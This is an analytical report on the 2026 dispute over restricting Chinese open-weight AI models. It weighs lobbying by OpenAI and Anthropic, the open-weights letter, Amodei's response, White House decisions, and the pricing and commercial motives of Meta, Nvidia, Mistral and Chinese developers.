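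Ball thought there was no need to ban open source, and called the idea "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion". He thought officials could instead use "soft law", or non-binding official guidance. For example, the Federal Reserve could warn about possible backdoors in Chinese models. The Decoder paraphrased him as saying that the rationale for the warning would not need to be well founded.

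The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes the most disputed lines. Ball wrote, "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He added that "you probably don't want to create so much regulatory risk" that the largest cloud companies stop serving Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". He concluded, "There's a happy middle ground here".

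David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suggested that the post might be a confession of regulatory capture. Ball replied that he had been predicting what the government would do, not advising it.

The wording fits both readings. "You probably don't want to" sounds like advice, and "happy" sounds approving. But people also use "you" when explaining someone else's decision, as a chess commentator does when describing a player's options. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticized the policy but still treated the post as a prediction. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models, which also makes a confession less likely.

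The forecast was fairly accurate. The Decoder cites an unnamed insider who told Axios that officials were taking a slower but longer-lasting approach than a ban, using purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. The disclosure rule that Reuters says officials were discussing in November would work in much the same way. But this doesn't show whether the forecast was only a prediction or also advice, since officials following good advice would have led to the same result.

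Even if the post is only a forecast, it describes a pretext, because officials would talk about backdoors while Ball's own objections to open weights were largely economic. He called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI development, presumably because labs that can't recover the cost of one model will spend less on the next. Truth on the Market objected that a government worried about cheap foreign products should bring an ordinary trade case and produce evidence of underpricing and harm. Vague security warnings would amount to protectionism without that burden of proof.

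But in this account the government is the one using the pretext. For the post to be evidence against OpenAI, Sacks would need to show that the company had asked officials to issue weak warnings or had supplied them. The quoted lines contain no such request. They do show that a senior OpenAI employee understood how warnings with little support could keep customers away from cheaper rivals, and described the method without objecting to it. They give no reason to think that OpenAI's leaders disbelieve their own claims about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

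### What the labs reportedly sought in private

On 22 July Axios reported that the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI responded that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and that they showed the need for a national framework for the government to evaluate new models quickly. It said open source had a place in that framework, but the company had not explained how it would work.

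The two labs were asking for different rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic had endorsed a bill that would require independent tests every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

The New York Times followed on 25 July with a more detailed account, which The Indian Express' *Silicon Valley splits over closing the borders to Chinese AI* reprinted. Its main claims rest on different numbers of unnamed people:

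| Claim in the Times report | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied regulators, raising concerns about Chinese open-weight models | Five |
| Executives of both companies, and investors in them, tried to persuade regulators to increase restrictions on those models | Three |
| Executives at both companies were increasingly concerned that their head start was disappearing | Two |
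| Officials seemed more likely to treat Chinese models individually, as a security matter, than to impose a blanket ban | Four |

Some republished versions lose these distinctions. The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI*, for example, attributes the lobbying only to "sources".

The difference between five sources and three matters because a company can raise concerns about a rival's product without asking the government to do anything, and Anthropic had been doing so in public for years. The more serious claim is that the labs sought restrictions, but the Times did not say which ones. They could have ranged from a rule against federal agencies using K3 to sanctions that cut Moonshot off from every American customer. The Times also grouped executives with investors, whose lobbying the companies may not control.

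According to the three sources, the executives and investors cited the global economy as well as AI safety and national security. An openly economic argument is not a pretext. The claim about the lost head start bears most directly on motive, but two people's account of executives' anxiety doesn't show that the safety concerns were insincere. Anthropic has long argued that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders in AI, so its executives could fear falling behind for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both.

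Readers can't tell whether the unnamed people were officials, lobbyists or employees of companies on the other side. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Those two companies were on opposite sides of this dispute, so the lawsuit gave the paper no obvious reason to favour either.

A later Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, repeated that the two labs had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. In response, OpenAI said that open and closed models both have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment, so neither company denied lobbying.

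The same report described private lobbying against restrictions. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House, and prepared a counterargument through private messages, calls and video conferences. If private lobbying suggests a hidden motive, it suggests one on both sides. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

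### The letter defending open weights

Start-ups were the first to organise in public. On 22 July the Little Tech Association sent letters to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of 179 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026), the association warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of American start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, said a restriction would be "great for Anthropic" because start-ups would all have to buy from it.

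Larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" two days later. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted in support nine minutes afterwards. The signatories made three main arguments:

- Open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task.
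- They create competition among model developers and also among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications.
- They let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

The signatories also argued that openness can improve safety, since attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a legitimate concern, and they wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address it.

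The Nvidia copy from 24 July lists 25 organisations, among them Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and the investors Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were missing, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, put OpenAI's absence in the headline. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, and Amazon also appears on the later, longer list, but Anthropic never signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

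OpenAI's signature is weaker evidence against the Times report than it seems, because the company could sign the letter and still ask for measures against Moonshot. The letter doesn't mention China, although officials were considering restricting Chinese models, and it doesn't oppose compulsory testing, which OpenAI had proposed in June. OpenAI's public and private positions were consistent if it wanted only evaluations, but if it was lobbying for measures against Moonshot, signing made it look friendlier to open weights than it was in private.

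Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was similarly careful. The day before the letter came out, journalists pressed him about a ban. He said "We really believe in access" and that "having more models is a good thing", but did not quite say he opposed a ban. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suggested a commercial reason for OpenAI to oppose one. The company had needed to work closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may have feared giving officials more power to decide which models companies can offer.

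### Amodei's answer

Sacks treated Anthropic's absence as telling. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks was among those who said the company was lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors that threatened its business. Dario Amodei replied in his 27 July post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

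He wrote that his greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to deeply repress its own people. He considered it irrelevant whether such a government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army and security services. He also worried, though less, about cyberattacks, biological attacks and seriously misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could make those dangers worse, but that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not stop criminals.

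Amodei proposed three measures instead:

1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he said could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American models.
3. Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when governments hurry. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

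AI Central's *Cui Bono* observed that the proposals matched Anthropic's commercial position. Chip controls and action on distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in training its models, and might help the company more than the ban on use by American businesses that Amodei rejected. That ban would not weaken K3 for customers elsewhere, while a chip shortage would make Moonshot's next model weaker for every customer. A weaker model would also be less useful to criminals, whom the ban would hardly affect, so Amodei's preference does not show whether he was motivated by commercial interest or concern about safety.

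Amodei's proposed measures and his arguments for them predate K3, so its release can't have prompted them. Anthropic asked the White House for tighter chip controls in March 2025, and Amodei described both of his worries in a January 2026 essay. Earlier competition could still have influenced the arguments, since the March 2025 request came after DeepSeek released R1.

Anthropic could easily have ended the criticism by signing the letter, as OpenAI and Google had. Amodei instead did not sign and explained which sentences he disagreed with. That suggests his disagreement was sincere, though it doesn't show how much Anthropic's business had shaped it.

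### Whether the denial holds

Amodei's claim is accurate for Anthropic's main public submissions up to June 2026, in which the company did not ask for a general ban. But at the end of his post he denied only that he advocated a ban on open-weight models "as a category", and a government can keep particular models out of the market without such a ban. For instance, sanctions on Moonshot for distillation might make it unlawful for American companies to deal with the firm or use its models. Amodei asked for "policy interventions" against distillation and did not say whether he meant sanctions. So the Times report could be entirely correct without making his denial false.

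Shepard and Eastland wrote that Amodei denied Sacks's allegation about lobbying, but his denial was narrower. He denied seeking a ban on open weights and denied that his goal was protection from competition. He did not deny lobbying for measures that would hold Chinese developers back, and he asked for two such measures in the post.

Compulsory testing could act as a ban for some developers but not others. The proposals Amodei praised exempt less capable models, so start-ups and universities with such models would be unaffected. An American company with a very capable open-weight model might fail a test that a closed rival passed with the help of its filters. Amodei pointed to early research, some of it by Anthropic, on training methods that might make open weights safer. Until such methods work reliably, testing could stop some of the most capable open releases, which he would want if those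 models were dangerous.

For Moonshot, the requirement could become the kind of ban that Amodei called useless. If Congress made testing compulsory and Moonshot released its next model in Beijing without submitting it, American regulators could only forbid cloud companies and other American businesses to use it, which would not stop criminals abroad. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem when he wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's agreement. He thought agreement on biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too. Without China's agreement, compulsory testing in the United States would protect American labs from competition with Moonshot more reliably than it would protect the public from misuse.

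That is a serious objection to the policy but poor evidence of a pretext, because the idea had support well beyond Anthropic and some of that support predated K3. On 14 July, two days before Moonshot's announcement, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to test models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Senator Mark Warner called for compulsory tests that month. Just Security published an article arguing for testing Chinese models instead of banning them, on the grounds that government and industry had nearly agreed on tests before and after release.

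### What the White House decided

The administration did not give the closed labs what they had reportedly sought. According to the later Times report, Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spent weeks debating how far to intervene. Five people told the paper that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After Silicon Valley protested, officials set these options aside for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive.

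Amodei also lost the argument over testing. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told American AI companies that the government's new voluntary testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The article sometimes describes the exemption as covering open-weight models in general, so it is unclear whether American ones are also exempt. The exemption probably made little difference to Moonshot, since a Chinese company was unlikely to volunteer its models for inspection by the American government. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that week that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished writing it.

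The exemption left closed labs facing voluntary government tests that did not apply to their cheapest rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to capture the regulator, they had failed at this point, but that failure does not show that they never tried.

By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 16 November, however, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to stop Chinese companies from getting round export limits by renting American chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that data centres abroad must identify the final users when they serve companies in China and several other countries. The rule also requires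 additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is close to the first of Amodei's three measures, and it could slow the training of Chinese models whether or not their developers publish the weights. American companies could still download the weights that Moonshot had already released.

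## What closed labs stand to lose, and what they have released

During the July 2026 dispute over Kimi K3, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy has reason to prefer open models except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed" (quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players*). Price lists, usage data and the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale now allow rough estimates of that financial interest. Open-weight models have taken some customers from the closed labs and pushed down prices, but Anthropic's revenue has still grown very quickly.

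### Why many sellers mean a low price

Suppose a hosting company spends $1 on computing to process a million tokens with an open-weight model, and charges $3. A second host can download the same weights, charge $2 and still make a profit. Both hosts run the same model, so customers lose nothing by switching, and the first host has to cut its price too. The hosts keep undercutting each other until the price is not far above $1. Some open-weight models have had more than 20 hosts.

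The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives another reason for the low prices. It says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing. That could explain why DeepSeek's own service is cheap, and how a developer can afford to give away a model that was expensive to train. It doesn't explain low prices at an American host, which pays for its own servers. The committee also says that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If developers used those agreements to charge hosts, prices would rise again.

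### One company's monthly bill

Take a company whose customer-service software reads 1 billion tokens a month and writes 200 million. The September 2026 list prices in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI* would produce these bills, ignoring discounts for repeated input:

| Model | Type | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Monthly bill |
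|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $4 | $20 | $8,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3 | $15 | $6,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | $4,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | Open-weight | $0.30 | $1.20 | $540 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Open-weight | $0.15 | $0.60 | $270 |

Sol costs about 30 times as much as V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. This matches the House committees' November report, which, according to Uren, found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. But some Chinese models cost more than American ones, as Kimi K3 does compared with Claude Sonnet 5. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes Chinese labs cutting prices by as much as 99% within six months, and at least one of them deciding to charge as much as the leading American labs.

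Prices per token also exaggerate the saving. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models tend to use more tokens than closed ones for similar tasks. If V4.1 Flash wrote three times as many tokens as Sol to answer the same customers, its off-peak bill would be $510, and Sol would cost about 16 times as much instead of 30. The company would save even less if the cheaper model made more mistakes that staff had to correct.

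Many businesses now use expensive models only for the hardest work. The coding company Cursor estimated that building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. Splitting the job between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own Composer model cost $1,339, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor has a reason to publicise a comparison that favours Composer, but the example shows how a closed lab can lose most of a customer's spending without losing the customer.

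### Tokens and dollars on a routing service

The most detailed public usage figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to the models they choose. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled close to 80% of its tokens and took nearly 96% of the revenue, according to research by Nagle and Yue that MIT Sloan summarised. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reported that Chinese models averaged 11% of the service's traffic that year but have had more than 30% every week since 8 February 2026. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens from American customers went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

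Open models can have a large share of usage but a small share of revenue because they are cheaper. In the 2025 study, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. At those prices, if open models processed 60 million tokens and closed models 40 million, open models would have 60% of the usage but 16% of the revenue ($13.80 of $88.20).

Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in the month to August 2026 were Chinese, but users spent more on American models, according to The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. At Vercel, which also routes requests, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Vercel's customers still spent nearly two-thirds of their money on Anthropic's models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

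OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of worldwide spending on running AI models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people willing to use open models, because its purpose is to let them switch between models. OpenRouter's data leave out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they make open models look more popular than they are.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. OpenRouter can't count what companies run on their own machines or buy directly from a host. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). OpenRouter's figures alone can't show which error is larger, so AI Central's *The Undercut* was wrong to present them as proof that Chinese models had captured nearly half of "US enterprise AI traffic".

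### Growing revenue, falling prices

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Third-quarter revenue was another $16.8 billion. The company's sales multiplied in the same months that open-weight models took over much of OpenRouter's traffic.

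Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so Anthropic added roughly $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third. Competition from open-weight models may have contributed, but thezvi mostly blames customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, some customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and OpenAI's release of an impressive rival, GPT-6 Astra.

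Closed labs have clearly lost some sales. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions of dollars. But according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written before Kimi K3 came out, most large customers would be harder to lure away because they have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their software development and compliance procedures.

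The effect on prices is easier to see. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 and later cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. Not all of this is due to open weights, since the closed labs also compete with each other and none has kept the best model for long. The investment research firm Morningstar calculated that the price of the same amount of AI work at the same level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024.

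Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan told TechCentral.ie that even a further 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. That would not necessarily protect the labs' profits, because extra usage needs extra computing. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, or about $1.8 billion. If it had charged 20% less, with the same usage and costs, its revenue would have been $3.4 billion lower and it would have lost about $1.5 billion.

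Anthropic can't easily cut those costs. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Cheap rivals threaten the profits it needs to justify its investments, though not its survival in the near future, because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Dean Ball's argument that open weights slow AI development is based on the same threat to profits.

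Investors already care about those future profits. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned them that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". By then, shareholders who had floated a valuation of $2 trillion in August had lowered their expectations to about $1.5 trillion, mainly because growth had slowed. A company about to sell shares therefore has a strong interest in limiting cheap competition, even while its sales are rising.

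### The timing of the warnings

Max von Thun and Kristy Loke told Tom's Hardware in November 2026 that they saw both safety and commercial motives in the labs' warnings. Von Thun said that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", or lasting protection against competitors, and are vulnerable as they seek money from public investors. He does not want governments to let the labs form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete.

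Loke was suspicious of the calls for slower development because Chinese models were competing on price. The financial figures give this suspicion some support, since a slowdown that bound everyone would protect prices. But a slowdown would also be costly for Anthropic, which earned more than 80% of its revenue last quarter from models less than six months old. Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone, according to thezvi. A lab that feared AI but expected less careful rivals to overtake it would take that position, and so would a lab that cared only about market share.

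A commercial motive fits the timing of the earlier warnings less well. Dario Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that he was worried about large open-source models. Two years later, closed models still earned nearly all the revenue on OpenRouter, where customers could easily switch to an open model. Amodei was therefore not reacting to a large loss of sales, though he might have foreseen the competition.

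Anthropic's prospectus also complicates the claim about regulatory capture. In it, Anthropic warns that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not strong evidence that Anthropic expects to lose from regulation. If it does, it would gain more commercially from measures that hold back Chinese developers, such as the chip controls it has requested, than from domestic testing rules.

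### What the labs give away

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its more capable Gemini models closed. Anthropic has not released a comparable open-weight model.

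It is tempting to rank the three companies by sincerity on this basis, but concern for safety and the pursuit of profit often lead to the same decision:

| Conduct | If safety is the motive | If profit is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the most capable models closed | Likely, because new dangers appear there first | Likely, because customers pay most for them |
| Publishing a weaker model | Likely, if tests find little added risk | Likely, if it attracts users without replacing paid models |
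| Keeping an old model closed after open ones have overtaken it | Less likely, because publishing it adds little risk | Likely, if it still sells or could help competitors |
| Publishing a model that competes with the company's best product | Possible, if the model is safe | Unlikely |
| Refusing to sell a capable closed model | Likely, if the model is dangerous | Unlikely |

Gpt-oss belongs in the second row. OpenAI's tests before release suggested that it added little biological risk, which would satisfy a cautious developer. It also performed worse than the closed o3 model in those tests, so customers who wanted the best results still had a reason to pay. After R1, some customers were going to use an open-weight model anyway, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer its own. The release does show that OpenAI doesn't treat every open-weight model as an unacceptable danger.

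Google's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. It can afford to give Gemma away because it earns money from advertising, and its cloud business can profit when customers rent computers to run open models. Anthropic has neither source of income and told investors that AI tools bring in "substantially all of our revenue". Based on profit alone, we would therefore expect Google to publish more than Anthropic, whatever their leaders think about safety.

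Old models are a better test of whether danger is the main reason labs keep their models closed. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Once people can download an equally capable model, the marginal risk of publishing an old Claude model is probably small, apart from what it might reveal about newer versions. In March 2024, Anthropic itself considered most or all existing systems safe to release openly. By that standard, danger can't be the main reason it has kept its models from that period private.

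A company doesn't need a safety reason to keep a product it sells private. Anthropic's decision not to publish those old models would be evidence of a pretext only if the company claimed they were too dangerous to publish.

The last row of the table offers some evidence in Anthropic's favour. In April 2026 it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of the model's hacking ability, giving up sales while its revenue was growing rapidly. A lab interested only in income would normally have sold its best model to as many customers as it could serve, though the publicity may have been worth something. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported five months later that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which anyone could download for free, could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level.

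## The commercial interests of those who defend open weights

If Bill Gurley is right that nearly everyone in the AI economy except OpenAI and Anthropic has reason to prefer open models, then most companies that defend open weights also have something to gain. Critics ask whether the closed labs would warn about open weights if they had no product to protect. Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz face a similar question about whether they would defend open weights without a commercial interest in them. This is hard to answer for a company whose interest has never changed, so Meta is the most useful case. It began selling access to its models in 2026, and its conduct before and after can be compared.

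### Making a complement cheap

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. In a 2002 essay the software developer Joel Spolsky observed that smart companies try to turn their products' complements into commodities, which many sellers offer at close to cost.

Companies that rent out chips, sell cloud services or sell software built on AI models gain when good models are free. A hospital might be willing to pay up to $10,000 a month for a system that summarises patients' notes. The chips to run it cost $5,000 a month to rent, and a closed lab charges another $7,000 for its model. The total is $12,000, so the hospital buys nothing. If an equally good model is free, the hospital pays $5,000 and the owner of the chips has a new customer.

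Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, so it profits when more organisations run models. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't need the closed labs to fail. But a market with a few large customers would be risky for Nvidia, because those customers can bargain hard or switch to other chips. Anthropic already runs much of Claude on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Thousands of hospitals and start-ups running downloaded models have much less bargaining power.

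Nvidia's commercial interest in open weights grew in September 2026, when it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. Both companies had signed the July letter defending open weights. A law against publishing weights would now threaten the business Nvidia has agreed to buy, as well as some of Nvidia's chip sales.

### Investors and a European champion

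The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made its version of the accusation to the NTIA in 2024, a few months after leading a large investment in Mistral. In 2025 it led the first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) compares Meta's model with other American open-weight models, including Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Many of a16z's other start-ups buy access to models, so they benefit from low prices. But a16z also bought shares in OpenAI in 2023, so it would recover part of any loss if closed models won.

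The firm spends heavily on politics. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a16z, a leading defender of open weights, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a closed lab, were among the backers of Leading the Future. This group of political committees had more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Neither group campaigns mainly about open weights, so the donations are evidence of the donors' views on regulation in general.

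Mistral's lobbying was more closely tied to openness. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act govern general-purpose models through codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral had lobbied for lighter regulation, with help from the former minister Cédric O. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying technology. Mistral's supporters presented it as an open European alternative to the large American companies. The final Act kept binding rules but exempted many open models from some of the paperwork.

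On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after EU governments approved the text of the AI Act, Mistral launched its best model, Mistral Large, and kept the weights private. The same day it announced that Microsoft would sell the model through its cloud service and invest €15 million. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said the talk of a European champion now looked like a front for Big Tech lobbying.

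The investment alone doesn't justify that conclusion, since it was about 4% of the €385 million Mistral had raised in December. The private weights are better evidence against Mistral. The company was probably already developing Mistral Large while it sought lighter rules as a champion of openness. Its practice has varied since then. It published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. When it announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, the weights were not yet available (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

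### Chinese developers

Alibaba's reasons are the easiest to explain, because it publishes many of its Qwen models and sells cloud computing that customers can use to run them. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable cloud business, yet they publish the same models they sell access to. DeepSeek's licences also let any cloud company host its models and keep the proceeds, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

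A company that cared only about this year's sales would be unlikely to release its model weights in most markets. But many foreign businesses refuse to send data to China, and downloadable weights let them use a Chinese model without doing so. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave two further reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought secrecy gave a developer only a temporary lead, and that publishing brought respect and helped attract talented staff. Ilya Sutskever also cited recruitment when he privately defended OpenAI's early openness in 2016.

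Each of these explanations could be true whether or not a Chinese developer believes that open weights are safe. Alibaba will have less commercial interest in publishing its best models if sales of its closed Qwen4-Max grow.

### Meta before it sold models

In his July 2024 letter on open-source AI, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not threaten its income or research budget as it would a closed lab's, according to Fortune (2025). He added that this was one reason several closed providers lobbied governments against open source. Meta's business model also explained its own behaviour, since it earned its money from advertising and could therefore afford to publish weights.

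Zuckerberg also defended open weights because he did not want a rival to control AI the way Apple controls the iPhone, where Meta's apps have to follow Apple's rules. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* presented this as central to his case. This commercial reason isn't a pretext, because he gave it openly.

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg named two circumstances in which Meta might stop publishing its models. He said that Meta would not release a model whose new abilities made publication irresponsible, and that the economics would be harder if the model itself became the product, because releasing it would make Meta's own product a commodity. When Meta later kept a model closed, either condition could have been the reason.

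### Meta's decisions since 2025

The first sign of a change came in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in another letter that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reproduces the passage. Llama 4 had disappointed that April, and Meta was spending billions of dollars on a new laboratory to catch up.

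The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta then began selling access to an updated version at a low price. Zuckerberg said that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", and *Meta Sparks A Price War* observed that Meta could subsidise its own prices with advertising income.

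By August, Muse Spark 1.2 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, judging by the discounts in DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. A company that sends the model 1 billion tokens a month and gets back 200 million would pay $2,100, compared with $8,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A cheaper tier would cut the bill to $140 if the company let Meta train on its data and accepted a limit of 60 requests a minute. Meta was therefore putting pressure on its rivals' prices while keeping its own weights private. Publishing weights is only one way to get the cheap models that the complement strategy requires.

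On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggested Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta was also behind in April, when it kept Spark closed.

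The promised release took a little over nine weeks. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta launched Spark 1.3 in the meantime and would not say whether it would publish the weights. On 12 October Meta launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed and sold to businesses and subscribers. Three days later it kept its promise by publishing Muse Spark Open, based on Spark 1.2, which was no longer its best product.

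### Principles, caution or sales

Principle, caution and commercial interest could each explain these choices, but they lead to different predictions. Zuckerberg's stated principle is that nobody should control advanced AI alone, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he warned in his August essay of the risks if a few companies, institutions or governments controlled it. A developer motivated by caution would keep dangerous models closed, while one motivated by commercial interest would protect whatever it was selling.

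| Decision | Spreading control of AI | Caution about danger | Protecting sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, open, July 2024 | Fits | Fits, if Meta's tests were sound | Fits, because Meta sold no access |
| Muse Spark, closed, April 2026 | Does not fit | Possible, but Spark was weak at coding | Fits, because Meta soon sold access |
| Muse Glimmer, open, August 2026 | Fits | Fits, because the model is small | Fits, because Meta had a better model to sell |
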